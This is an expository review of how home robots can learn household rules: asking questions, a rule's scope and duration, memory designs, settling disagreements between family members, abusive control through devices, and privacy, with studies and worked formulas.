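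Its mistakes were also fairly cautious. It did something the person wanted left alone in 9% of cases, and more often it skipped a task it should have done. Many errors came from odd ratings by the language model, which once marked a pot as involving an open flame. Five people are too few to show how well this would work for others, but the low agreement between them suggests that one default for chores would suit few people.

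One participant liked watering the plants but was usually too busy, and wanted the robot to do it on weekdays and send a reminder at weekends. The robot could not have learned this just by watching. The mother's reasons would be just as useful. If she says she enjoys the washing, the robot can leave it to her, and if she says nobody else will do it, the robot can offer to.

### When a question is worth asking

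A question interrupts someone once, but the robot can use the answer many times. Under the earlier rule for overriding a default, a robot that can't ask picks the option with the lower expected cost, which is p × U for keeping the default and (1 − p) × O for leaving it. A reliable answer removes that cost each time the situation comes up:

value of asking = N × the smaller of p × U and (1 − p) × O

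N is the number of times the robot will use the answer. For the family with mixed habits, the chance that bread goes in the fridge is 27%, and either mistake carries a penalty of 1. An answer therefore avoids an average penalty of 0.27 per loaf. If interrupting the family carries a penalty of 2, asking is worthwhile for eight loaves but not for one. The robot should ask once about bread and remember the answer, unless it would soon find out by looking in the fridge.

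The robot also has to choose a good question. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, studied this for putting groceries in a fridge. Their robot first sees two demonstrations of how a user does it. A language model then proposes five preferences that would explain both demonstrations, and writes yes-or-no questions that could tell them apart. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain:

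information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each candidate preference. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Five equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2.32 bits. A question that separates two of them from the other three reduces the entropy by 0.97 bits on average, while one that separates one candidate from the other four reduces it by 0.72. The best questions therefore split the candidates as evenly as possible.

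The robot stops asking once it has a plan that would be close to the best one under any of the rules it is still considering. Suppose the user put milk on the top shelf, which could mean that dairy goes there or that drinks do. If the robot only has more milk to put away, it doesn't need to know which rule is right.

In 100 test cases, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the user's 58% of the time, asking an average of 2.15 questions. Guessing from the demonstrations alone worked 35% of the time. When a language model decided for itself what to ask and when to stop, it asked between seven and eight questions but reached only 39%. Asking more questions doesn't help much if they are poorly chosen. However, another language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would tire of answering.

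*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) returns to having the language model choose when to stop asking questions. The model holds a short conversation with the user, up to a set limit, and then turns the answers into written rules.

*APRICOT*'s stopping rule doesn't depend on how recently the robot last interrupted someone. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds this for a robot that helps with tasks such as cooking. The robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. This spaces the questions out, but the threshold doesn't depend on how much the answer matters. A robot could be as unsure which of three shelves to put the jam on as it is about the grandmother's heart pills, but it should be much quicker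 to ask about the pills.

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also measured the burden on real people. In *EgoAsk*, 18 people tidied personal objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. In one round the robot asked questions while they tidied, in another it asked afterwards, and in a third they had to decide for themselves what to teach it. The figures are average burden ratings on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

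| Burden | Robot asks during tidying | Robot asks afterwards | Person decides what to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Having to recall what they did with an object | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant overall, but those in the interruption row are not. Eleven people preferred questions during tidying, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to take the lead. The participants were 19 to 33 years old and spent about an hour in a laboratory, so they may have been more patient than a family would be after a month of questions.

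One participant said they would hardly have thought to mention what their belongings were for or where they usually kept them if no one had asked. Household rules probably go unmentioned in the same way. A family that has taken its shoes off at the door for ten years may not think to tell a robot about it.

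## Where a learned rule applies and when it lapses

At two o'clock one afternoon, the robot in the example household starts vacuuming the hallway, and the father says, "Not now, Grandma is asleep." The robot should stop. But he hasn't told it what to do tomorrow, in the kitchen, or when the teenager is asleep.

A rule's scope has four dimensions: people, places, times and situations. Dey and Abowd, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, list identity, location, time and activity, almost the same four, as the main types of context for software. They add that a designer can use this information to work out why something is happening. The reason for a rule often determines its scope. The father gave his reason, but at least six rules still fit what happened.

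| Possible rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Stop vacuuming this once | Someone stops the robot during her next nap too |
| No vacuuming at two in the afternoon | A parent vacuums at two while she is awake |
| No vacuuming outside her room while she sleeps | Someone stops the robot in the kitchen during a nap |
| No vacuuming anywhere while she sleeps | A parent vacuums the kitchen during a nap and nobody minds |
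| No noise of any kind while she sleeps | The family runs the blender during a nap |
| No vacuuming while anyone sleeps | A parent vacuums on Saturday while the teenager is still in bed |

The family also stops the vacuum at nine, when the grandmother goes to bed. A rule against vacuuming while she sleeps would explain why they stop it both then and during her nap, and it wouldn't apply when she is away. A robot that went by the clock would wake her from naps. But a robot can read a clock much more easily than it can tell whether someone is asleep behind a closed door, so designers may be tempted to store the rule as a time.

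Until the robot has better evidence of how broadly a rule applies, it should choose the reading whose mistakes do the least harm. If a father tells it not to vacuum while the grandmother naps, it is sensible to apply the rule to the whole house, since crumbs on the floor matter less than waking her. The robot could also ask him whether it may vacuum downstairs during naps. Permissions usually call for a narrow reading. If a parent tells the robot to let the plumber in, it should admit only that plumber, and only for that visit.

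Language models tend to apply feedback too widely. *RLVF* (2024) found that models trained on a piece of verbal feedback also followed it on requests it didn't cover, although a modified training method greatly reduced the problem. Assistants that use written memories can make a similar mistake. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), an assistant carried a user's setting from one context into another in 26.9% of the pairs tested.

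### Permanent changes, recurring exceptions and one-offs

The robot also has to work out how long a rule will last. The grandmother might have started napping every day on her doctor's advice. She might have flu, in which case the naps will stop in a week and return with her next illness. Or she might be catching up on sleep after a wedding. On the first afternoon, the robot sees the same thing in all three cases.

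Statisticians and computer scientists call a change in the pattern behind a stream of data "concept drift". In *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), drift has occurred between times t and u if

P_t(X) ≠ P_u(X)

where P(X) is the probability distribution of the observations. A single odd observation is an outlier, not drift. A short run of observations that follow a different pattern is a "blip", and designers have to decide how short it must be for their own field. A system that adapts to a blip may perform worse afterwards if it can't tell that the blip has ended and restore its old model.

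The paper's example of a blip is Cyber Monday, when online shops hold large sales. But it comes every year, so a shop that discarded the day's figures as unusual would be unprepared for the next one. The grandmother's flu is also a recurring exception. The robot should set its usual rule aside while she is ill, return to it when she recovers, and keep what it learned for next time. It should replace the old rule after a permanent change and keep it after a one-off.

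The Nest, an early learning thermostat, couldn't distinguish a temporary change from a lasting preference. It built a heating and cooling schedule from the adjustments people made. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed one. One man had turned the temperature down for his visiting daughter, who was pregnant and disliked the heat, and he complained that the Nest then treated the change as a daily preference. People with regular schedules were often content with it.

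Yang and Newman suggested "exception flagging", in which a device learns from everything except the adjustments that people mark as unusual. They warned that people might not know at the time whether an adjustment was an exception. If the device forgot a flagged adjustment, it would also be unable to use it when the daughter visits again, as she may. It would be better for the father to say "while she's here", so that the device can stop applying the adjustment when she leaves and apply it again when she returns.

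A temporary rule should need less evidence than a permanent one. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of personalized assistants, from social media records. They treated interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation as short-term because these may expire when the event is over. Each explicit action supporting a preference, such as a like, scored 1 point, and each implicit one, such as watching a video nearly to the end, scored 0.5. A long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term one needed only 3.

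Those thresholds suit social media, where each person produced thousands of events in a month, but a family will never correct its robot that often. The principle still applies at home if the robot drops temporary rules as readily as it adopts them. One correction is enough to keep the robot quiet for the afternoon, but not to change its schedule permanently. When the temporary rule lapses, the robot should return to the family's rule of quiet from nine, not the shared default of ten.

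### A simulated illness that returns

In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested whether a robot can keep what it learns during a temporary change. They simulated homes with two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. After 13 ordinary days, one resident fell ill, stayed home for ten days and then recovered. During the illness, some of the resident's things moved. For example, a glass that was usually in the kitchen was more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand.

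The robot had to answer questions about where objects were. It could look in up to three rooms per question, and each time it recorded every object in the room. Nobody told it about the illness. The researchers compared five kinds of memory:

- **Last-seen** uses no language model. It lists every room where an object has turned up, most recent first, and searches in that order.
- **History only** shows a language model the object's past sightings and lets it choose a room.
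- **History and notes** also has the model write notes about the household and revise them every night.
- **Claim store** keeps only notes, each with a condition under which it is supposed to hold.
- **ACE-style playbook** also keeps only notes, which the model adds to, rewrites and merges.

The first two columns of figures cover 2,480 questions per method in ten homes. The last two come from a separate run in three homes, where the same resident fell ill again on day 32. They cover only objects that had moved to another room, and show how many percentage points the first-room score fell on the first day of each illness compared with the four days before.

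| Memory | First room right | Found within three rooms | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% | 57 | 29 |
| History only | 85.2% | 95.9% | 47 | 25 |
| Last-seen | 82.1% | 95.0% | 59 | 31 |
| Claim store | 77.0% | 86.9% | 51 | 48 |
| ACE-style playbook | 76.0% | 85.3% | 66 | 63 |

The three methods that kept sightings did not differ reliably from one another, so writing notes as well added no measurable benefit. Last-seen beat both notes-only memories, but partly because it updated its list after every room it opened. When the researchers let it update only at night, as the notes did, it matched the claim store. The claim store provides better evidence for keeping sightings, because its score rose from 75.8% to 79.9% when it was given that day's sightings and to 84.1% when it was given the full history.

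A week after the resident recovered, the three methods that wrote notes held 426 notes placing an object where it had gone during the illness. None of them mentioned the illness. The model had attached a time of day to 238, "always" to 133, a person being at home to 12, and some other condition to 43. It had recorded what changed without the reason, so it could not determine when the notes would be true again.

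The model could use the reason when it was given one. In eight further runs, the researchers told it the night before that a resident was ill and staying home. It predicted which rooms that person's things would move to, and for 47 of the 59 questions about them the next day, the answer was in one of those rooms. But in seven of the eight runs it later dropped the illness from its notes. In one of those, it saw the resident in the office once and decided the illness was "not supported", while recording in the same update that his glass was on the nightstand.

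When the illness returned, the methods with sightings lost about half as much accuracy as they had the first time, while the notes-only methods lost nearly as much as before. To check the cause, Wang and Srivastava reran three methods with all sightings from the first illness deleted. The loss for the last-seen method went back up from 31 points to 61. The loss rose by about 8 points for history only and about 15 for history and notes, both within the margin of error.

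On the first day of the second illness, Last-seen found 81% of the moved objects within three rooms, compared with 23% on the first day of the first illness. It records no situations, so it couldn't detect that the illness had returned, but its list included the bedroom as another place to try. The version that updated only at night kept the same rooms on its list, and its first guess did not improve. Keeping sightings may therefore help a robot recover quickly from a wrong guess more than it helps it guess right.

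The evidence about the second illness is thin. It comes from three simulated homes, with 4 to 11 relevant questions in each on the day the illness returned. The researchers used one language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and the simulated robot identified every object correctly. A stronger model might guess that someone is ill and keep that in its notes. The illness affected the same person both times, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot could apply what it learned to somebody else.

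### HabitusMem

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, designed a memory that records the conditions Wang and Srivastava's notes lacked. Each record has four fields:

- The **claim** is a fact, preference or constraint, such as a liking for spicy food.
- The **evidence** identifies the messages or actions that support it.
- The **scope** is where it applies, such as "always" or "this delivery only".
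- The **status** is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it.

A small language model writes these records and passes them to a larger model, which answers the user or carries out the task. Whenever the history or the request changes, the small model goes back to the raw history and writes only the records that the request needs, instead of repeatedly rewriting old notes. HabitusMem therefore depends on somebody keeping the raw history.

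Lu and colleagues tested it with two larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change or who ask the assistant to forget something. VitaBench 2.0 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences that appear, change and disappear. An assistant has to order deliveries, arrange visits to shops and restaurants, and book travel for these users. Each cell gives the Qwen score first, then the DeepSeek score.

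| Memory | PersonaMem-v2, correct answers | VitaBench 2.0, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% / 26.6% | 9.0% / 8.3% |
| Best other compact memory | 48.9% / 43.8% | 31.4% / 31.7% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% / 48.4% | 32.9% / 35.7% |
| Full history | 56.9% / 52.7% | 33.8% / 31.2% |

HabitusMem beat the other compact memories on both tests. The full history gave better answers on PersonaMem-v2, but it was about 62 times as long. On VitaBench, HabitusMem completed 13.1% and 12.8% of tasks on all four attempts, compared with 13.0% and 11.0% for the full history. At these rates, no method was reliable enough to run a household's errands unsupervised.

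The four fields account for only a small part of the improvement. A version trained to write plain sentences without them scored 52.4% and 46.5% on PersonaMem-v2, within two points of the full system. Choosing records to fit the request mattered much more. Accuracy fell to 40.0% and 33.9% when the small model wasn't given the request.

Recording a rule's limits doesn't ensure that a model follows them. Lu and colleagues tested this with short histories on ten topics. In some, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the question was about the user alone. Qwen answered all ten of these questions correctly, but DeepSeek got only two right. When the user had withdrawn a preference, Qwen answered one of ten questions correctly and DeepSeek two, even though all ten memories marked the preference as withdrawn.

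A home robot's designers shouldn't rely on the planner to follow labels for a rule's status and scope, because ordinary software can check these and remove any rule that doesn't apply before the rules reach the planner. When a family withdraws a rule, the robot should keep a record of the withdrawal. If it deleted the rule but kept the observations behind it, it might infer the same rule again a month later.

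### What a stored rule should record

Suppose that a week after the father's correction, the mother stops the robot in the kitchen during another nap. Its record could then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No vacuuming |
| Scope | Whole home, at any hour, while the grandmother is asleep |
| Source | Father and mother, both spoken; grandmother not asked |
| Dates | First heard 3 November; last confirmed 10 November |
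| Evidence | "Not now, Grandma is asleep" (hallway, 14:00); stopped in the kitchen (14:20) |
| Status | Active |

The robot can use a rule's recorded source to determine whether it heard the rule or inferred it, and whom to ask about it. The recorded dates help it notice when nobody has confirmed a rule for a long time. Age alone shouldn't cancel a rule, because people who obey one have no reason to repeat it, but it is a good reason to ask whether the rule still applies. The robot can use the recorded situation to recognize when to apply the rule again after a break.

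The robot needs to keep the evidence behind a rule because its first interpretation may be wrong. If it kept only "no vacuuming at two", it couldn't later work out that the rule was about sleep. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that repeated rewriting can strip out the conditions under which a lesson applies. GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of a set of visual puzzles when it had to keep rewriting its notes, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% when it used the raw records. They also point out that raw records grow without limit and that a system eventually has to generalise from them.

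A home robot's record of what it sees can take up little storage. Wang and Srivastava's robot recorded less than 75 kilobytes of sightings a day, or under 30 megabytes a year. But it also noted by name who was in each room it looked into. A year of these records would show when the grandmother stays in bed and how often the teenager is home alone. The family might not want that information on a company's servers, or even available to each other.

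A robot can get much of the benefit from less revealing records. Last-seen used only a list of rooms for each object, without names or times, and came within about three points of the best method. Such a list can still expose private information, such as a pill bottle being in the teenager's room, but far less than a log of people's movements would. However, the robot can't use the list to work out why things moved.

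The value of old records also depends on how quickly the robot could learn the same thing again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, studied this with artificial streams of data. When an earlier pattern returned, a system that kept only recent data was right 17% to 51% of the time at first, compared with at least 99% for one that had kept data from the pattern's earlier appearance. But a system that simply cleared its memory when it detected the change reached 81% to 88%. Under idealised conditions, and leaving aside the first batch of data, they show that the average gain from stored records is

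gain = (1/J) × Σ max(0, A − R_j)

Here J is the number of batches of data that arrive while the pattern lasts, A is the system's accuracy with stored records, and R_j is the accuracy it reaches by relearning from j batches.

During a ten-day flu, stored records might let the robot find things 80% of the time from the second day on. If it would otherwise manage 50% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% after that, the records would raise its ten-day average by (30 + 10)/10 = 4 percentage points. If it would otherwise stay at 50%, they would raise the average by 27 points. Keeping months of sightings is hard to justify for a glass that the robot can find again within hours. Such records are worth more for arrangements that are slow to relearn, such as where everything goes when relatives stay for a religious holiday.

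The family could tell the robot the rule directly. Once they have confirmed "no vacuuming upstairs when Grandma is ill", the robot can keep that sentence and the few corrections behind it, and delete most of its observations within whatever time limit the family accepts. But the sentence records information about Grandma's health. The robot doesn't need a diagnosis, so the family could name the rule "quiet week" and switch it on when she wants it.

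## Whose rule counts when members disagree

A robot can record who gave it each rule, but it still has to decide what to do when someone else in the home wants the opposite. It can't always follow "the household's preference", because a household may not have one. Suppose the father, mother and teenager in the example household rank three times for vacuuming the living room:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
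|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
| Mother | Afternoon | Evening | Morning |
| Teenager | Evening | Morning | Afternoon |

Two of the three prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. Whichever time the robot picks, a majority prefers a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

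Averaging can produce a result that nobody wants. If the father asks for vacuuming at 07:00 and the mother at 19:00, the average is 13:00, when both may be on work calls. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Taiwanese families about home energy use for *You Can't Just Automate It* and heard about a similar problem with hot water. A husband they call Brandon capped the water heater at 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water and then mix it with cold. His wife, Ashley, found 42°C too cold and raised the setting to 50°C in winter. The average, 46°C, would probably leave him still adding cold water and her still feeling cold.

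More data wouldn't settle these disputes. Partial pooling can improve a robot's estimate of what each person wants, but it doesn't determine whose wish the robot should follow.

If a system gives every instruction equal weight, whoever gives the most instructions gets the most control. Suppose the father sets the heating to 19°C eighteen times in a month and the grandmother sets it to 23°C twice. The average is 19.4°C, close to the father's setting. Speech recognition can make this worse. In one of the Taiwanese families, Google Home responded best to an eight-year-old boy and worst to his mother, so she often asked him to repeat her commands to it. A system that learned from those commands would attribute her wishes to him.

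Counting each person once would give the father and grandmother equal weight, but the resulting 21°C might still suit neither. The robot needs a separate record of what each person wants and an explicit rule for choosing between them.

### Six rules for settling a disagreement

Three disputes show how the possible rules differ. The teenager and the father, who bought the robot, want it to stay out of the teenager's bedroom, but the mother sends it in for laundry. The grandmother wants the living room at 23°C, while the other three want 20°C. A guest sleeping on the living-room sofa asks the robot not to tidy there before nine, but the family has it start at seven.

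| Who or what decides | Teenager's bedroom | Grandmother's heating | Guest's sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Robot stays out, because the father happens to agree | 20°C | Tidies at seven unless the father steps in |
| The parents | No answer, because they disagree | 20°C | Tidies at seven unless a parent steps in |
| The person most affected | Stays out | 23°C | Waits until nine |
| A vote | Stays out, two to one, if the grandmother abstains | 20°C, three to one | Tidies at seven if guests can't vote |
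| Taking turns | Goes in every other week | 23°C on some days | No help to a guest who stays one night |
| Separate rules by room or person | Stays out | 20°C in the living room, 23°C in her bedroom | Waits until nine if the room counts as hers overnight |

Letting the owner decide gives a clear answer and makes one person responsible for the robot. But buying a robot doesn't make someone a good judge of how warm to keep the house for a grandmother who lives there. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020) worried about the power that owners, including landlords, could have over the people who live with a device.

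A similar approach gives priority to whoever assigned the robot its task. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *COMMET*, designed a robot that handles interruptions according to its user's preferences. In their example, the user wants an apple put in the sink while someone else is washing their hands there. The robot could, for example, wait its turn or use a different sink, but the researchers think it should send the other person away if the user is in a hurry. They don't consider whether the other person is also in a hurry.

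Parents have a better claim than owners to set rules about children, because they are responsible for them. But that doesn't give parents authority over the grandmother, or help when they disagree with each other. A robot that listened only to parents would also be less safe, because children sometimes notice things that adults miss. In one family that Hong and colleagues visited, a father left a pan drying over a low gas flame, which burned all night until his daughter noticed it.

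The person most affected often has the strongest claim, especially when the effects on other people are small. One of the Taiwanese mothers leaves the staircase lights on when her mother-in-law stays, so that the older woman can move around safely at night. The heating is harder to judge, because the grandmother sits in the living room all day but the father may be uncomfortably hot and has to pay the bill. Favoring the person most affected also rewards people for exaggerating how much they mind.

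A vote treats everyone equally and works well for choosing a film. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so the grandmother would lose the vote on heating every day. Taking turns prevents one person from always losing, and suits music or dinner menus. It doesn't suit bedroom privacy, because the teenager would still think it unfair if the robot intruded every other week.

Giving each person a separate rule can remove the conflict. A water heater that could detect who was about to shower could supply 42°C to Brandon and 50°C to Ashley. Another Taiwanese mother does this without special technology. One of her sons gets hot easily and the other gets cold, so she gives them different blankets and lets the older one point a fan at himself.

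Separation can also isolate people. Heating the grandmother's bedroom to 23°C keeps her warm only while she is away from the rest of the family. A heated blanket on the sofa would be better.

A robot could therefore start by looking for an arrangement that satisfies everyone. If there isn't one, it should give priority to people's say over their own bodies and, to a lesser degree, their own rooms, as in the working order of priority. It could settle the remaining disagreements by turns or votes, while keeping track of who has been losing. But as one Taiwanese mother put it, "Technology can only help," and often the robot should just tell the people involved that their instructions conflict and let them work it out.

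### Deciding by the reasons people give

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that weighs people's reasons. Its example is a robot that tests older patients for frailty, for instance by checking their balance. When a test goes wrong, the patient and the caregiver may disagree about whether to repeat it.

The method works as follows:

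1. The two options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", each start with a base score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Each person wants, rejects or is indifferent to each option. There is a conflict if, for example, one person wants an option that the other rejects.
3. People give reasons, which also have base scores. A reason can support or attack an option or another reason. For example, "I'm short on time" supports "don't repeat" and attacks "repeat".
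4. The robot adds its own observations, such as signs that the patient might fall.
5. The robot calculates the final strength of each option and chooses the strongest. If there is a tie, it can ask for more information or use another criterion, such as efficiency.

The strength of an option or reason with base score b depends on E, the total strength of everything that supports it minus the total strength of everything that attacks it:

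strength = b + (1 − b) × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive

strength = b − b × E²/(1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Suppose the caregiver gives two reasons to repeat the test and the patient gives one reason not to, all with base scores of 0.5. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6. "Don't repeat" gets 0.4, so the robot repeats the test.

The patient then loses balance, which supports another reason, "possible risk of falling", and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. That reason attacks "repeat", so E falls to 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. "Repeat" drops to 0.495 and "don't repeat" rises to 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests. This change requires no retraining.

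A family could see which reasons decided a dispute and challenge them, which would be hard with a neural network trained on past decisions. But the method can favour people who are good at thinking of reasons. Suppose the mother gives three reasons for sending the robot into the teenager's room, each scoring 0.5: the laundry is piling up, she is busy, and it takes only a minute. The teenager gives one reason, "It's my room", with the maximum score of 1. The mother still wins, with 0.6 of the total score to the teenager's 0.4. Designers would have to protect the teenager's say over the room separately, so that several minor reasons couldn't outweigh it.

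The base scores also affect the robot's decision. In another of the researchers' examples, the caregiver doesn't want to repeat a test because too many patients are waiting, and the patient wants an accurate result. The caregiver's reason has a score of 0.9 and the patient's has 0.7, so the robot doesn't repeat the test. When some appointments are cancelled, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot repeats the test. Civit and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to caregivers' expertise could reduce patients' autonomy, and suggest adding a safeguard against people who manipulate the system.

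They evaluated the method by running it on every possible combination of the reasons in their example, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Caregiver | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

The robot rarely repeats the test, no matter who wants it to, mainly because about 94% of the combinations in each row include a risk of falling. Without the fall-related reasons, the results are much more balanced. For example, when the caregiver wants to repeat the test, the robot does so in 39.2% of combinations and doesn't in 49.5%.

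These percentages describe how the formula behaves, not how often real patients would get their way, because rare combinations count as much as common ones. The researchers took the reasons from sessions with patients and healthcare professionals, but didn't ask anyone whether the robot's decisions were fair. They also haven't yet tested the method in a real setting.

### Robots that pass on parents' reminders

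Many family arguments are about a rule that everyone knows but somebody isn't following. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) studied whether a robot could help by taking over the reminders. They worked with ten families to plan what a robot should say, to whom, where and under what conditions. Eight of the families then had a wheeled Temi robot at home for about four days.

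The robot drove to agreed places, took photos and used a vision-language model to check whether a reminder was due. In one home, it found two siblings doing homework together and suggested that they separate. Their mother said they had been grumpy and arguing, so the advice was well timed. Across the eight homes, the robot gave 77 reminders, 49 unprompted and 28 when someone checked its screen.

Parents liked handing over some of the nagging to a neutral messenger. Several families said the children took reminders better from the robot, and one mother said it didn't lose its temper. When asked, a boy in the Taiwanese study said a robot would be more effective than his mother "because it is not a person."

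The robot's tone was neutral, but it didn't treat parents and children equally. Most of its reminders were for children, partly because 16 of the 20 routines families could choose from were about them. One mother, who was arguing with her son about helping with dinner, jokingly asked the robot whether it had anything to say about family cooperation. The robot gave a short speech in favour of cooperation, which supported her side of the argument.

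Some children resisted the robot. One told it to shut up. Another spent most of his time upstairs on his iPad, possibly to avoid the robot's reminders about screen time. A third said he wasn't very motivated to obey because the robot wouldn't hit him, "unless it tells my parents."

The researchers suggest that involving parents could make reminders more effective, but warn that it might change family roles and raise privacy problems. A robot that reported disobedience would no longer be a neutral messenger. The study was too short to show whether the reminders would keep working once the novelty wore off. In several homes, the robot failed to dock and ran out of battery.

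An earlier survey suggests why makers may design robots to manage children. Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues asked 150 American parents to rate from 1 to 5 how helpful a robot would be with 48 routines (*Robots in Family Routines*, 2024). Studying for tests scored highest, at 3.47, followed by time limits on fun activities at 3.45. Visiting relatives scored lowest, at 1.7. Every category of children's routines scored higher than every category of whole-family routines.

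The parents disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points overall, so a single set of reminders would annoy many of them. The researchers didn't survey children, who might have been less enthusiastic about a robot that enforced time limits.

Cagiltay and Mutlu (2024), in *Supporting Long-Term HRI Through Shared Family Routines*, report, however, that parents wanted control over a robot without damaging their children's trust. Parents also worried that the robot might repeat a private conversation to someone else, such as a grandparent. A parent who secretly used the robot to check on their teenager could lose that trust, so the robot should tell the teenager which rules the parents have set and what it will report to them.

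### The extra power of whoever sets up the system

In many homes, one person chooses the devices, installs them and holds the main account. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call this person the "pilot user" and the others "passenger users". Pilots often end up with more control, even if nobody intended it.

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, found that people who are good with technology can use more of a device's functions, see more of what others in the home are doing, and restrict what those others can use. The people who took charge of the devices were usually men, according to a summary of the study in *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020).

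The problem persists in newer systems. A participant in *Control in Context*, a study by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), said his wife couldn't change routines he added in a particular app. One woman in the Taiwanese study had to use her husband's phone to change the air-conditioning schedule. Another man sometimes disabled a wall control so his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the voice assistant was broken.

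One apparent remedy is more detailed permissions. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes an app with such permissions, tested in seven homes for about a month. Users could be administrators, children or guests. The app could limit people to devices near them, let them use a device only when an authorised person was nearby, or have them ask for permission.

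Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then stopped using them. The only one that kept any was a group of roommates, who allowed only the occupant of each bedroom to control its lights. None of them had tried to control another's lights, but one said the restriction was comforting. The most common reason people didn't use restrictions was that they trusted each other. Some were also put off by complicated settings.

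Permissions can themselves create inequality. One woman gave her husband a child's access level because he had accidentally paired devices several times and caused confusion. This may have been harmless, but it took away his power to change the settings.

The participants had volunteered for a smart-home study and mostly got on well, so the findings don't show that trust is enough in every household. Protections matter most in homes where people don't trust each other, and in those homes the person who controls the permissions may be the one the others need protection from.

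### Instructions that serve to control someone

Abusers can use household technology against the people they live with. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) cites research by McKay and Miller on abusers who exert power by controlling the temperature, hot water and lighting. Zeng and Roesner cite evidence that abusers have harassed people by controlling devices remotely and disguised this as automatic behaviour.

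A robot can't reliably recognise abuse from a single command. Brandon limited the hot water because he disliked waste, but an abuser could set the same limit as a punishment and give the same explanation. The robot can more easily judge what an instruction does to the other person. It should be wary of instructions that cut an adult off from heat, light, food, medicine, the phone or the front door, especially if that person has objected or isn't supposed to know.

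Suppose the father tells the robot to keep the heating off when the mother is home alone, ignore her if she asks for it, and say the thermostat is broken. The robot can refuse without knowing his motive. If he has a good reason, such as a faulty boiler, he can tell her himself. That is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of leaving her cold and deceived in her own home.

Fixed rules could prevent much of this without requiring the robot to accuse anyone. Zeng and Roesner suggest letting anyone who is physically present use a device's basic functions, just as anyone in a room can use a light switch. A maker could guarantee this access for heating, lights, emergency calls and leaving the house, so that no administrator could remove it. The maker could also require an adult's agreement before anyone restricts that adult to a child's level of access. An abuser might pressure someone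 into agreeing, so the basic functions should work even at that level.

Hong and colleagues propose that a system show who changed a setting and why, and that defaults expire unless people reconfirm them. Under the first proposal, the woman who thought her voice assistant was broken would have known that her husband had disabled the control.

But openness can also endanger people. If the mother asks the robot for the number of a women's refuge, a log that her husband can read would expose her. A robot that accused him of abuse might provoke him. It would be safer for the robot to decline his instruction briefly, keep her request out of any record he can see, and give her information about help when she is alone and asks for it.

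Parents need more control over children than adults should have over each other, and Zeng and Roesner note that the same features can serve a careful parent or an abuser. But a parent's authority doesn't oblige a robot to enforce every punishment. One Taiwanese mother punished her sons for leaving lamps on by forbidding them to turn on the lights at night, which frightened them. She can relent if one of them is upset, but a robot with orders to refuse might leave him in the dark. The robot should turn on the light if he asks and leave the punishment to his mother.

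## Privacy norms inside the home and beyond it

Some household rules are about who should know what. Parents may expect to know when their teenager gets home, and the teenager may expect nobody to repeat what they say on the phone. If a mother asks a robot for the phone number of a domestic abuse refuge, the robot follows a rule of this kind by not telling her husband. To follow such rules, it has to consider who would learn a fact instead of just sorting facts into private and public ones, because a fact that one person ought to know can do harm when it reaches another.

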